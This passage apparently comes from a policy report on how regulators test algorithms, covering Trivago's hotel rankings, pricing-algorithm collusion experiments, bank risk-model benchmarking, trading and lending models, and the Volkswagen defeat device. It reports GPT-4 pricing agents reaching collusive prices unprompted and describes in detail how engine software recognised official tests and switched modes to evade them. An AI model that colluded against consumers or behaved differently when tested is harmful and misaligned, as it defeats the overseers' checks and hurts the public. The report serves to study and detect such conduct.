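
They also agreed that when the green offer was not the cheapest, the payment explained the choice more than any other factor. In 95.9% of those listings, the green offer came with a higher payment than the cheapest offer did. This finding helped the ACCC more than an overall ranking of the inputs because it covered the listings where consumers might lose money.

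An investigator could also test this more directly by giving every offer in a listing the same payment, rerunning the algorithm and counting how often the green offer changes. That would measure the effect of payments on these recorded offers, but it would not predict what would happen if Trivago abolished the payments, because booking sites might then change their prices and Trivago would need another source of income.

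### What the court accepted

The experts agreed that each method was valid for its own question, and the judge did not choose between them. Even in Parkes's results, the payment was the second most important input. The judge called the payment a "very significant factor" and found that Trivago had misled consumers.

Trivago's priority modifier depended heavily on a "landing page score", which Trivago described as a measure of the quality of a booking site's web page. Neither expert could analyse how Trivago calculated the score, and no Trivago employee gave evidence, so the judge refused to accept that the score worked as Trivago had described.

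Parkes also tried to show that the more expensive offers were better in other ways. He searched the live website on three days in July and August 2019 and found 85 listings in which the green offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. The offers often differed in features such as breakfast or cancellation terms, and the statistically significant differences favoured the green offer. Parkes inferred that a high payment signalled a good offer. The judge rejected this because neither expert knew how booking sites decided their bids. Parkes had also not estimated what the extra features were worth, and his searches could not include the offers that Trivago had filtered out.

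The court protected Trivago's secrets while publishing the main findings. The two experts testified together in closed court, but the parties claimed confidentiality for only limited parts of the experts' reports, and the judge wrote the public judgment without referring expressly to those parts. Readers can therefore see the experts' percentages and the reasons for accepting or rejecting them, but not the minimum payment.

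The trial also revealed that a consulting firm, Keystone Strategy, had given Parkes substantial help with his reports. The judge was satisfied that the opinions were Parkes's own, but said the reports should ideally have described the firm's role. Large tests usually need a team, so a regulator would be wise to record who wrote the code and who ran each test.

On appeal, Trivago argued that Bajanov's model was irrelevant because it looked only at the algorithm's results, not at how it produced them. In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument and dismissed the appeal. The judges saw no convincing reason why a court could not draw inferences about an algorithm from its outputs. The ruling is encouraging for regulators that have good records of a system's behaviour but cannot rerun it.

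The ACCC's *trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates* quotes Sims as saying that the rankings were "based primarily" on payments. The court did not make that finding and held that the ACCC did not have to prove it, because it was enough that many green offers were neither the cheapest nor better in some other way.

Trivago eventually had to pay A$44.7 million. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), users clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest, at an estimated extra cost to consumers of about A$30 million after cancellations. These figures came largely from Trivago's business records, because an analysis of three days of rankings could not show how many people had clicked or booked.

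The penalty judgment also shows why the records have to include the prices the algorithm used. Trivago stored offers for up to four hours to keep its website fast. An investigator who reran an old search with a booking site's latest prices could get a different top offer even if the algorithm had not changed.

### Forcing a price cut to test for collusion

A high price is not enough to prove that pricing algorithms are colluding, because it could reflect high costs or strong demand. The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt describe collusion as a scheme in which companies reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. An experimenter can look for punishment by forcing one algorithm to cut its price and watching how the others respond.

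Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) did this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their basic market, two companies sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first company sells:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither company. Both companies charge about 1.47 if each maximises its immediate profit, and about 1.92 if they act together as a monopoly.

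Each company uses Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm learns from trial and error. The algorithm can choose among 15 prices and remembers the two prices from the previous period. It keeps a table with an estimated long-run value, Q, for every price in every situation, and updates the relevant entry after each sale:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + 0.95 × best Q in the next situation)

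The learning rate, α, controls how quickly new experience replaces old estimates. The 0.95 means profit in the next period counts almost as much as profit now. Nobody programs the algorithms to collude, and they cannot send each other messages.

The experiment then has four steps:

1. Let both algorithms try prices at random, and gradually reduce the experimentation.
2. Continue until neither has changed its strategy for 100,000 periods.
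3. Compare their profits with the competitive and monopoly levels.
4. Force one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow the strategies they have learned.

The algorithms typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect monopoly would have brought. With three companies the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its price too. Both then returned to their earlier high prices over several periods.

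Such a response discourages price cuts by making them unprofitable. If both companies charge 1.92, each earns about 0.34 per period. One of them could earn 0.41 by cutting its price to 1.66 while the other still charged 1.92, a gain of 0.07. If the other then responds with a single period of competitive pricing, both earn only 0.22 in that period, and the company that made the cut loses about 0.11, more than it gained.

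However, a price cut in response to a rival's may be ordinary competition rather than punishment. A company that saw its rival charge 1.66, and expected that price to continue, would maximise its immediate profit by charging about 1.55. Competition would then push both prices down towards 1.47. The return to high prices is better evidence of collusion than the initial drop.

### Harrington's proposal for a law based on tests

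Even a clear result from this experiment might not prove an offence. EU competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between companies, but lets each company adapt independently to its rivals' behaviour. The prohibition may therefore not cover two algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating.

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposed banning pricing algorithms with properties that support collusion, such as a rule that punishes a rival's price cut. Courts look for communication between human managers because they cannot read the managers' minds. But an algorithm's strategy is in its code and learned values, so an authority can examine these or feed the algorithm data and record the prices it sets.

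Harrington suggested running learning algorithms in simulated markets to decide what to ban. Some markets would end in high prices and others in competitive prices, and researchers would look for properties that appear only with the high prices. They would then check whether banning those properties would also stop algorithms from competing efficiently.

That last check is essential. The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt note the objection that monitoring and reacting to competitors is a normal part of competition. A shop that quickly matches a rival's discount may help its customers, and a broad ban could slow it down.

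Looking only for punishment is also a problem, because high prices can arise without it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proves this in a model where one seller uses a learning algorithm that performs well by a standard measure, and another seller then chooses its best pricing strategy against that algorithm. Prices can end up close to the monopoly level although neither strategy contains a threat. A test that forces a price cut and checks for punishment could miss this entirely.

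### Do the algorithms collude with strangers?

With typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms took about 850,000 periods to learn, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Companies could train their algorithms in a simulation first, but those algorithms would then compete against others trained elsewhere.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained algorithms together until they colluded, then matched them with algorithms from other training runs. Collusion consistently broke down and prices fell to the competitive level. The algorithms had overfitted, meaning they had learned strategies that worked only with their training partners. Collusion survived better when the researchers restricted the strategies the algorithms could learn, which left less room for overfitting.

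This weakens the case for banning an algorithm because it colluded with a copy of itself in a laboratory. It also suggests that authorities should look for companies that coordinate the design of their algorithms or buy the same software. A sandbox test should ideally use the algorithms that actually compete with one another. If the authority freezes these algorithms, it can test whether they already collude, but not whether they would learn to do so after another year in the same market.

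*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence from German petrol stations that this may happen in a live market. In places with two competing stations, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms, and the increase began about a year later. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing behaviour, so the evidence is less direct than an experiment, but it still gives authorities a reason not to dismiss the laboratory results.

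### Auditing the prices instead

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing the data that a seller's algorithm collects while it sets prices, so the auditor doesn't need to recreate the market. The audit measures regret, the extra profit the seller could have made with different prices. For each price the seller charged, the auditor checks whether another price would have earned more over all the periods when that price was used, given the market conditions at the time.

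In Calvano and colleagues' market, if both sellers charge 1.92, each has a regret of about 0.07 per period, because it earns 0.34 when it could have earned 0.41 with a different price. If both charge the competitive price of 1.47, the regret is zero. A seller that keeps passing up extra profit may be doing so because it expects its rival to retaliate. It could also just have a poor algorithm, in which case it would fail the audit without colluding.

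The auditor has to estimate how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The original method therefore required an algorithm to try every available price at least occasionally. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) relaxed this requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. Their audit uses the highest regret consistent with the recorded data. A seller with too little data may fail the audit because the auditor cannot rule out high regret.

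They also showed that a seller can pass the audit by pretending to have higher costs. In the example above, the monopoly price of 1.92 would look like an honest best choice if the seller claimed that each product cost 1.53 instead of 1. An authority would have to check accounts and invoices to establish a reasonable range of costs. This may still be easier than obtaining several companies' algorithms and running them together, but the audit depends more on the company's documents than it first appears.

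### Language models that set prices

A company can now use a language model to set prices instead of training a special algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pricing agents based on GPT-4 in a market similar to Calvano and colleagues'. The agents received recent prices and profits, and wrote plans for later use. Although their instructions did not mention collusion, the agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, far sooner than the Q-learning algorithms had.

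Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on the agents' prices. The agents set higher prices when their prompt included a warning not to undermine profitability than when it included a reminder that a lower price usually brings more sales. Their written plans and other tests suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. An authority could perturb a company's own prompt in the same way. It would have to test the deployed system rather than the model alone, because two companies using the same model could get very different results.

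Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that agents colluded less when they differed in patience or in access to data. Collusion also fell when there were more competitors or when language models competed against Q-learning algorithms. Differences in model size did not reduce collusion, because the smaller and larger models could settle into leader and follower roles. A test with two identical agents may therefore exaggerate the risk in a varied market, but it could be fairly realistic where most sellers use the same service with similar instructions.

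## What does financial supervision show about testing firms' models?

Banks and trading firms have to test their algorithms routinely, whereas competition authorities usually examine an algorithm because they suspect a problem. In most cases the firm runs the test and a supervisor compares or reviews the results. American examiners went further with lending models and built alternative versions to see whether a lender could have used a fairer one.

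### Forty-three banks, the same imaginary portfolios

A bank that trades shares, bonds or currencies must hold capital against possible losses. With its supervisor's permission, it can calculate the amount using its own risk model, so two banks with identical positions may arrive at different amounts. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, measures these differences by having banks run their models on the same hypothetical portfolios every year.

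The latest results are in the EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026). They cover 43 banks in 13 countries, which is every EU banking group with an approved model of this kind. The exercise had four steps:

1. The EBA specified 105 financial instruments and combined them into 168 portfolios. Banks entered the positions in their systems on 30 January 2025 and then left them alone.
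2. Banks reported what each instrument was worth at 5.30 p.m. on 6 February. If a price fell outside the middle half of the reported prices, the national supervisor looked into it and could ask for a new one.
3. Banks ran their risk models on the portfolios and reported the results for 2 to 13 June.
4. The EBA compared the results and gave national supervisors a list of outliers to examine.

The price check in step 2 has the same purpose as the unchanged rerun in the marketplace example. If two banks disagree about what a contract is worth today, they have probably entered different contracts, so comparing their risk models would be pointless. In the 2024 exercise, the average price dispersion for currency instruments fell from 19% to 3% after the EBA clarified how to enter one type of contract, so much of the apparent disagreement had come from unclear instructions.

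### How far apart were the models?

The main risk measure is value at risk (VaR). Here it means the loss that a portfolio should exceed over ten days only 1% of the time, according to the model. The EBA measures dispersion by comparing the upper and lower quartiles of the banks' results:

dispersion = (Q75 − Q25) / (Q75 + Q25)

For the portfolio that combines all the main asset types, the upper and lower quartiles of reported risk were 704,288 and 530,232. The dispersion, which is their difference divided by their sum, is 174,056 / 1,234,520, or about 14%. A bank at the upper quartile reported 33% more risk than a bank at the lower quartile for the same positions.

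| Risk measure | What it estimates | Average dispersion, 2024 | Average dispersion, 2025 | Upper quartile divided by lower, at the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | Losses under recent market conditions | 14% | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed VaR | Losses if a past crisis year were repeated | 21% | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge | Losses over a year from defaults and credit downgrades | 44% | 43% | 2.5 |

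The models disagree most about rare events, where supervisors most need reliable answers. Banks have the least data on these events and have to make the most assumptions about them.

Stressed VaR varies between banks partly because each bank chooses a crisis year to suit its real portfolio. When the EBA looked only at banks using 2008–2009, dispersion for the combined portfolio fell from 22% to 10%. Those banks may also be alike in other ways, so the crisis year may not explain the whole drop. A cleaner test would be a perturbation in which every bank reruns its model with the same crisis year and changes nothing else.

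The EBA also checked some of the banks' calculations. Most banks estimate VaR by historical simulation, which applies past market movements to today's positions. These banks had to submit a year of simulated daily profits and losses for each portfolio, from which the EBA calculated VaR itself. The EBA's figure should be close to the bank's if both use a similar period of data, so a large gap suggests a mistake or an undisclosed difference in method. Other regulators that let a company run its own test could also ask for the raw outputs along with the final result.

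### What an outlier proves

The EBA calculates the standard deviation without the top and bottom 5% of results, then treats any result more than two standard deviations from the median as an outlier. An outlier shows only that the bank's result is unusual. The bank may have entered the position wrongly. Some banks, for instance, still reported bond prices without the interest accrued since the last payment. A bank may also have permission to model only part of the risk, or have a better model than its competitors.

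National supervisors answered questionnaires about 39 of the banks. They found that 25 did not deviate from the benchmarks, and they considered the deviations at another 12 justified. Of the two banks without a good explanation, one had underestimated its capital requirement and the other had overestimated it. Supervisors classed both cases as low priority. They planned or reported action at three banks, only one of which had a deadline for improving its model.

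This could mean that the models are sound, or that supervisors accept explanations too easily. The most common explanation was a difference in methodology, which describes the problem more than it justifies accepting it. Another was that the test portfolios did not resemble the bank's own, which is a fair point for a small bank with a specialised business. The EBA also warns against drawing conclusions about real capital levels from imaginary portfolios.

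Banks' models can agree and still be inaccurate. Two-thirds of the banks use historical simulation, and 57% use the minimum one year of data. After a calm year, they could all underestimate the next crash. The average dispersion of value-at-risk estimates was about a quarter in the 2021 exercise, and the European Banking Authority thinks calmer markets are part of the reason it has fallen since.

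A better check of accuracy is to count the days when losses exceeded the model's estimate. Banks with too many such days have to multiply their VaR by a larger number when they calculate capital. The multipliers in the 2025 exercise were less reassuring than the questionnaires. Of the 43 banks, 31 had a multiplier above the minimum of three, because of excess losses, a supervisor's surcharge or both.

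*Article 78 Supervisory benchmarking of internal approaches for calculating own funds requirements*, part of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, requires supervisors to investigate banks that diverge significantly from their peers. They must take corrective action if a bank's approach clearly underestimates its capital requirement for reasons other than differences in risk. But the correction must not push banks towards a preferred method or cause herd behaviour. A regulator that sent the same 1,000 loan applications to ten lenders would need a similar rule, or lenders might learn to copy the median.

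The European Banking Authority (EBA) is not collecting results from internal market-risk models in 2026, because it expects most banks to move to a standardised method under new trading rules. Common formulas reduce the spread between banks' results. The EBA (2026) reported an average dispersion of 8% for the main part of the standardised method, although it flagged seven banks for further review.

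### Trading algorithms and simulated stress

A faulty trading algorithm can do damage in minutes, while an error in a risk model may go unnoticed for months. In 2012 a coding error cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. EU rules known as RTS 6 therefore require firms to test trading algorithms in an environment separate from live trading. Firms may use their own environment or one provided by an exchange or software vendor, but they remain responsible for the result. They must also check that each algorithm communicates properly with the exchange's systems and set limits on its first live trades.

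RTS 6 also requires firms to stress test their systems' capacity each year, using twice the highest number of messages the systems handled in the previous six months. This test is easy to specify and check, but passing it is weak evidence that the algorithm would make sensible decisions in a crash.

The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU, as Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* explains. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten trading firms followed them. The FCA read the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings. It does not report running any of the algorithms itself, so its findings are about the quality of the firms' testing, not how the algorithms behave.

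The quality of firms' testing varied a good deal. Some firms invented stressful scenarios, some replayed data from past crises, and others did both. The better firms quickly added new episodes of market stress to their test data and ran simulations frequently, even when they were not launching or changing an algorithm. Weaker firms' tests were too simple or covered too few scenarios. Some firms tested their algorithms without formal, written procedures, which would make it difficult for a supervisor to repeat the tests.

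It seems sensible to test an algorithm under both past crises and invented scenarios. A replayed crisis is realistic, but its recorded orders cannot react to what the algorithm does. An invented scenario can include such reactions, but only the ones its designer thought of.

According to the FCA, firms that bought their algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the product. An investigator may therefore need access to the vendor, even though it does not trade. The FCA also found that some firms used simulations mainly to check that an algorithm worked, and looked for misconduct such as market manipulation only after the algorithm had started trading. Such simulations can miss misconduct, because a fast and stable algorithm can still place orders that mislead other traders.

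Many firms already keep inventories of their trading algorithms that would help with a rerun. These describe what each algorithm should do, who owns it and which markets it trades on, and some also list its risk limits. An investigator could use the description of intended behaviour to decide what counts as a failure.

The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. It also required two firms to attest formally that they would make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). An attestation makes someone at the firm accountable, but the FCA still relies on the firm's own statement. The FCA could rerun a few of the stress tests at firms where it has doubts.

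### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

The United States tried and failed to give a regulator direct access to trading algorithms. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In December 2015 it unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The rule would have required some trading firms to register with the CFTC, apply specified risk controls, and keep their source code in a repository that the CFTC could inspect without a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge.

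The CFTC argued that the law already requires registered firms to keep their books and records open to inspection, and that it needed access to information to oversee automated markets. It said critics had misread the proposal, which did not require firms to submit their code regularly or store it with the government. In November 2016 it offered a compromise under which its staff could get the code only with a subpoena or a "special call", either of which the commissioners would have to approve. They voted 2–1 to publish the revised plan, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Pushes Forward with Reg AT, Source Code Provision as Giancarlo Dissents*.

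In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, Giancarlo (2016) makes the most detailed case against the CFTC's proposal to obtain source code by special call. The CFTC could already obtain the code with a subpoena, which allows the owner to dispute the scope, timing and manner of the demand. A special call would remove that protection without saving time, because it would also need a vote. The proposal also did not stop the staff who oversee markets from passing the code to the enforcement division.

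Giancarlo also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Hackers had recently stolen 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency, and an attack had crashed the CFTC's own servers a week before the statement. The confidentiality laws the CFTC cited were already in force and specified no technical safeguards. Giancarlo suggested reading the code at the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and returning it afterwards. Another objection was that foreign governments would copy the rule, and that the United States could hardly complain about Chinese demands for source code while making similar demands itself.

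The argument about subpoenas is strong when the CFTC suspects a particular firm of wrongdoing, but weaker for routine supervision, where a supervisor may want to compare 20 firms' algorithms without suspecting any of them. The security objection is mostly an argument for better safeguards, as Giancarlo's own suggestions show.

The CFTC abandoned its plan, Regulation AT, in June 2020 by a vote of 3–2. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), it specifically rejected making firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, also objected that the plan would have locked in a list of risk controls from 2015 while technology changed. The CFTC instead proposed three short principles requiring exchanges to prevent and manage disruptions. Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who dissented, replied that opposition to a few parts of Regulation AT was no reason to discard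 the rest.

The duty to keep source code was worth saving because it would have preserved old versions for a later subpoena and was much less intrusive than a duty to hand the code over.

The dispute over Regulation AT was also largely about reading code. The rule did not require the CFTC to approve or test algorithms before firms used them. Letting the CFTC send market data to an algorithm and record its orders would have avoided some objections about stolen code. Firms would still have had reason to worry, because someone with enough of an algorithm's inputs and outputs can work out parts of its strategy.

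### Looking for a fairer lending model

Changing the inputs of a lending model can show that it treats two applicants differently, but an examiner has to change the model itself to find out whether the lender could have built one that predicts defaults equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

This question comes from American law on disparate impact, which covers policies that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. A lender could traditionally defend such a policy by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would also meet that need. In a January 2025 special edition of *Supervisory Highlights* on advanced technologies, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described how its examiners had looked for alternatives to credit card lenders' scoring models.

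The CFPB examiners used open-source software that automatically searches for versions of a model with smaller disparities. Some versions appeared to reduce the disparities for Black and Hispanic applicants while predicting about as well as the originals. The CFPB did not name the lenders or publish the models, so outsiders cannot check whether the changes reduced accuracy, or by how much.

The search also depends on knowing applicants' race, which American lenders generally may not ask about except when making mortgage loans. Analysts usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are often wrong for individuals but can be useful for comparing large groups.

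The policy did not last long. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The same month, the CFPB said in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. In November 2025 it proposed removing disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination. Supporters of the change argue that disparate impact law pushes lenders to choose models with race in mind, which they consider discriminatory in itself.

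States can still apply their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had failed to test its underwriting model for disparate impact. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing.

### Upstart and its monitor disagree about accuracy

Upstart's lending model had a more public examination. The online platform uses machine learning to assess borrowers, partly on their education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

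That test was a perturbation with black-box access, and it covered only a few invented people. Upstart then agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax act as an independent monitor. It could examine results for real applicants and test alternative models. Relman Colfax published its final report in March 2024.

The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants and looked for versions of Upstart's model that would narrow the gap. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a fairer version could lose and still be a workable alternative. The monitor proposed accepting a loss within the statistical uncertainty around the original model's performance. Upstart replied that even a small loss could matter to its business.

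Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model approves 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.75. An alternative model approves 33% and 40%, which raises the ratio to about 0.83. On a standard scale of accuracy, the original scores 0.720, with a margin of error of 0.006, and the alternative scores 0.716. Both sides could have a point, because the alternative scores lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

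The alternative passes under the monitor's rule because 0.716 lies between 0.714 and 0.726. But the two models assess the same loans and make many of the same mistakes, so a direct comparison would have a smaller margin of error. It might show that the alternative is worse by between 0.002 and 0.006. The result under the monitor's rule also depends on the amount of data. With four times as many loans, the rule's margin would shrink to about 0.003 and the same alternative would fail.

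The bigger problem with Upstart's position is that if any real loss of accuracy rules out an alternative, a lender that has already optimised its model for accuracy can reject almost every fairer version. It would be better to estimate the loss in money, for example as extra defaults per $1 million lent, and then argue about whether that cost is reasonable. A regulator or court would still have to decide, but it would have an estimate of what the fairer model would cost.

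### Markets where the traders are AI agents

Supervisors are also starting to consider what happens when AI systems trade with one another. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that such systems might learn that they can profit from market stress, and then act in ways that make it more likely. Testing one firm's algorithm against recorded prices would probably miss this behavior.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee replaced the human traders in a classic experiment on herding with language models. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what others have done. Traders herd when they ignore their own clue and copy earlier trades. The language models relied on their own clues more than human participants had, which suggests that AI trading might cause fewer bubbles.

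The result changed when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to maximise profit. The models could then be led to herd when copying others was the profitable choice. Real trading firms are likely to give such instructions, so the reassuring result without them may come from the less realistic experiment. As with the pricing agents, a supervisor would get better evidence by using the firms' own prompts.

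## What did the diesel emissions cases teach about official tests?

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test lasted. A supervisor can usually assume that a bank's risk model works the same way whether or not anyone is checking it, but that assumption was false for these cars. On the road they emitted nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA had approved these cars since the 2009 model year. The first clear evidence against them came from a university team using portable instruments.

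### A test that a carmaker could learn by heart

Regulators approve a new car model largely on the basis of a laboratory test. The car's wheels turn on rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, while the car stays in place. A driver follows a schedule that sets the speed for each second, and instruments measure the exhaust. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the main American schedule, the FTP-75, which simulates a city trip with frequent stops and covers 17.77 km in 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes).

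The schedule is public so that an independent laboratory can repeat the test and treat every carmaker alike. But this means carmakers know exactly what the test involves, and the computer that controls the engine already receives the car's speed, temperature and running time. A car on a motorway at 100 km/h covers almost 17 km in its first ten minutes, nearly the length of the whole FTP-75 test. Software that compares distance with time can therefore detect quite early in many ordinary journeys that the car is not being tested.

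Carmakers had exploited fixed test conditions before. In the early 1990s, laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to use a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

American law defines a defeat device as one that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions such as starting the engine or protecting it from damage. Regulators therefore don't have to prove that the software was designed to recognise a test, although such proof makes an innocent explanation much harder to believe.

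### West Virginia University takes three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. The award was about $69,000, roughly a third of the budget the team had proposed (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three cars on five routes in California with measuring equipment on board. They also drove one car almost 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Two of the cars went through the standard test at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air quality regulator. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the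 two cars with high emissions as Volkswagens.

| Car | NOx control | NOx on the five routes, compared with the limit | NOx in the standard laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | A trap that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injected into the exhaust | 5 to 20 times | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit |
| C (another maker) | Urea injected into the exhaust | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route | No result given |

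Both Volkswagens emitted well below the limit of about 0.043 g/km in the laboratory, so comparing their road results with the limit understates the discrepancy. Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as it had in the laboratory.

Some differences between laboratory and road emissions have innocent causes. Hills and hard acceleration raise emissions, and car B met the limit on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control. Cold starts could not explain the results, because a cold engine usually emits more NOx, and the laboratory test included a cold start while the road trips began with a warm engine. Car C was a useful comparison because it used the same kind of NOx control as car B and met the limit on most routes. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to these three cars, and their results did not yet prove that anyone had cheated.

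### Volkswagen's explanations and California's new test

CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen why the road results were so high. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, employees who knew that the software was the main cause responded with test results, data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical and technical problems. The exchange went on for over 18 months as the officials' questions became more specific. Volkswagen later accepted the prosecutors' statement of facts as true in its plea agreement.

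Volkswagen improved its cheating software during the investigation. Its engineers believed the clean mode put too much stress on the exhaust system, so in 2014 they changed the software to start in road mode and switch to the clean mode only when it recognised a test. They also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has little reason to turn during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars through software updates, and told regulators and customers that the updates would address durability and emissions problems.

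CARB tested the updated cars in 2015 and still found too much NOx. Its letter to Volkswagen of 18 September 2015 describes a laboratory schedule that repeated the middle part of the FTP-75. NOx rose as the test went on. CARB had perturbed the test by changing only the sequence of driving, so a fault that appeared on hills or in traffic could not have produced that result.

None of the technical problems Volkswagen had suggested explained CARB's measurements, and the regulators made clear they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its 2.0-litre diesels contained a defeat device. The EPA and CARB made the case public on 18 September (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

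Regulators needed more than test results to get Volkswagen's admission. They could also stop the company from selling next year's cars, which made delay expensive. Few of the authorities that can now demand access to AI systems have such direct control over a developer's next product.

A week after the announcement, CARB told all carmakers that it would screen their diesels with additional tests. CARB's *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW) 2016 Test Group* (2015) reports that by 2 November, less than six weeks later, it had used non-standard test schedules to find evidence of a defeat device in larger 3.0-litre cars as well. The EPA and Canada's environment ministry had found similar evidence in their own tests. CARB says Volkswagen and Audi officials then told regulators that the problem extended to all their 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2016. The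 second discovery was much faster mainly because officials now knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

### Reading the engine's software

The road and laboratory tests showed what the cars did, but not how the software decided that it was in a test. Contag and colleagues worked this out without help from Volkswagen or from Bosch, which made the engine computer and wrote its code. They used three kinds of material:

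- Function sheets, which are Bosch's diagrams of how each part of the software behaves. Car enthusiasts who modify their engines had been trading these online.
- Files that link names and units to addresses in the software, from the same community.
- Firmware images, the complete software as installed in an engine computer. Many came from a Volkswagen website that supplies official updates to repair shops.

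They could not be certain that every traded document was authentic, so they checked important parts against the firmware itself.

The recognition logic had the innocuous name "customer-specific acoustic condition". In the versions described, it treated each journey as a possible test until its checks ruled one out. Later versions compared the distance travelled with up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair gave the minimum and maximum distance a car could have covered at each moment of a particular test. Once the car's distance had fallen outside every pair, the software switched to road mode. Several pairs closely matched official test schedules, including the FTP-75.

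The software could misclassify a real journey as a test without defeating its purpose, because the car would just run cleanly for a while. A tester therefore had to depart from the known schedule far enough, and for long enough, to push the car outside every pair of curves. During a shorter unusual test, the car could have kept running cleanly and appeared to pass.

To search for the same logic on a large scale, Contag and colleagues built a program called CurveDiff. It reads the firmware without running it, in four steps:

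1. Find every place where the software looks up a value on a curve.
2. Group lookups that use the same input, such as the time since the engine started, but different curves.
3. Check whether the software uses the two results as the lower and upper ends of a range.
4. Compare the curves with the published test schedules.

CurveDiff found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 firmware images spanning eight years. In 268 of the 406, the test recognition could affect how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated, one of the main ways of reducing NOx. The extracted settings confirmed that it did so in 247. The team analyzed whatever firmware it could obtain, so 406 out of 926 is not a reliable estimate of the share of affected cars on the road. Four images from late 2014, when CARB was already investigating, also contained the steering wheel check.

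The diesel cases suggest some qualification to the CMA's view that running code is generally more powerful than reading it. Official laboratories had run these engines many times and missed the cheating because they gave the software the inputs it expected. Contag and colleagues read the code because they could not easily run it outside a car, and they estimate that their approach is at least a hundred times faster than analysing cars on a dynamometer. They also had a big advantage over the original regulators, because Volkswagen had already admitted cheating.

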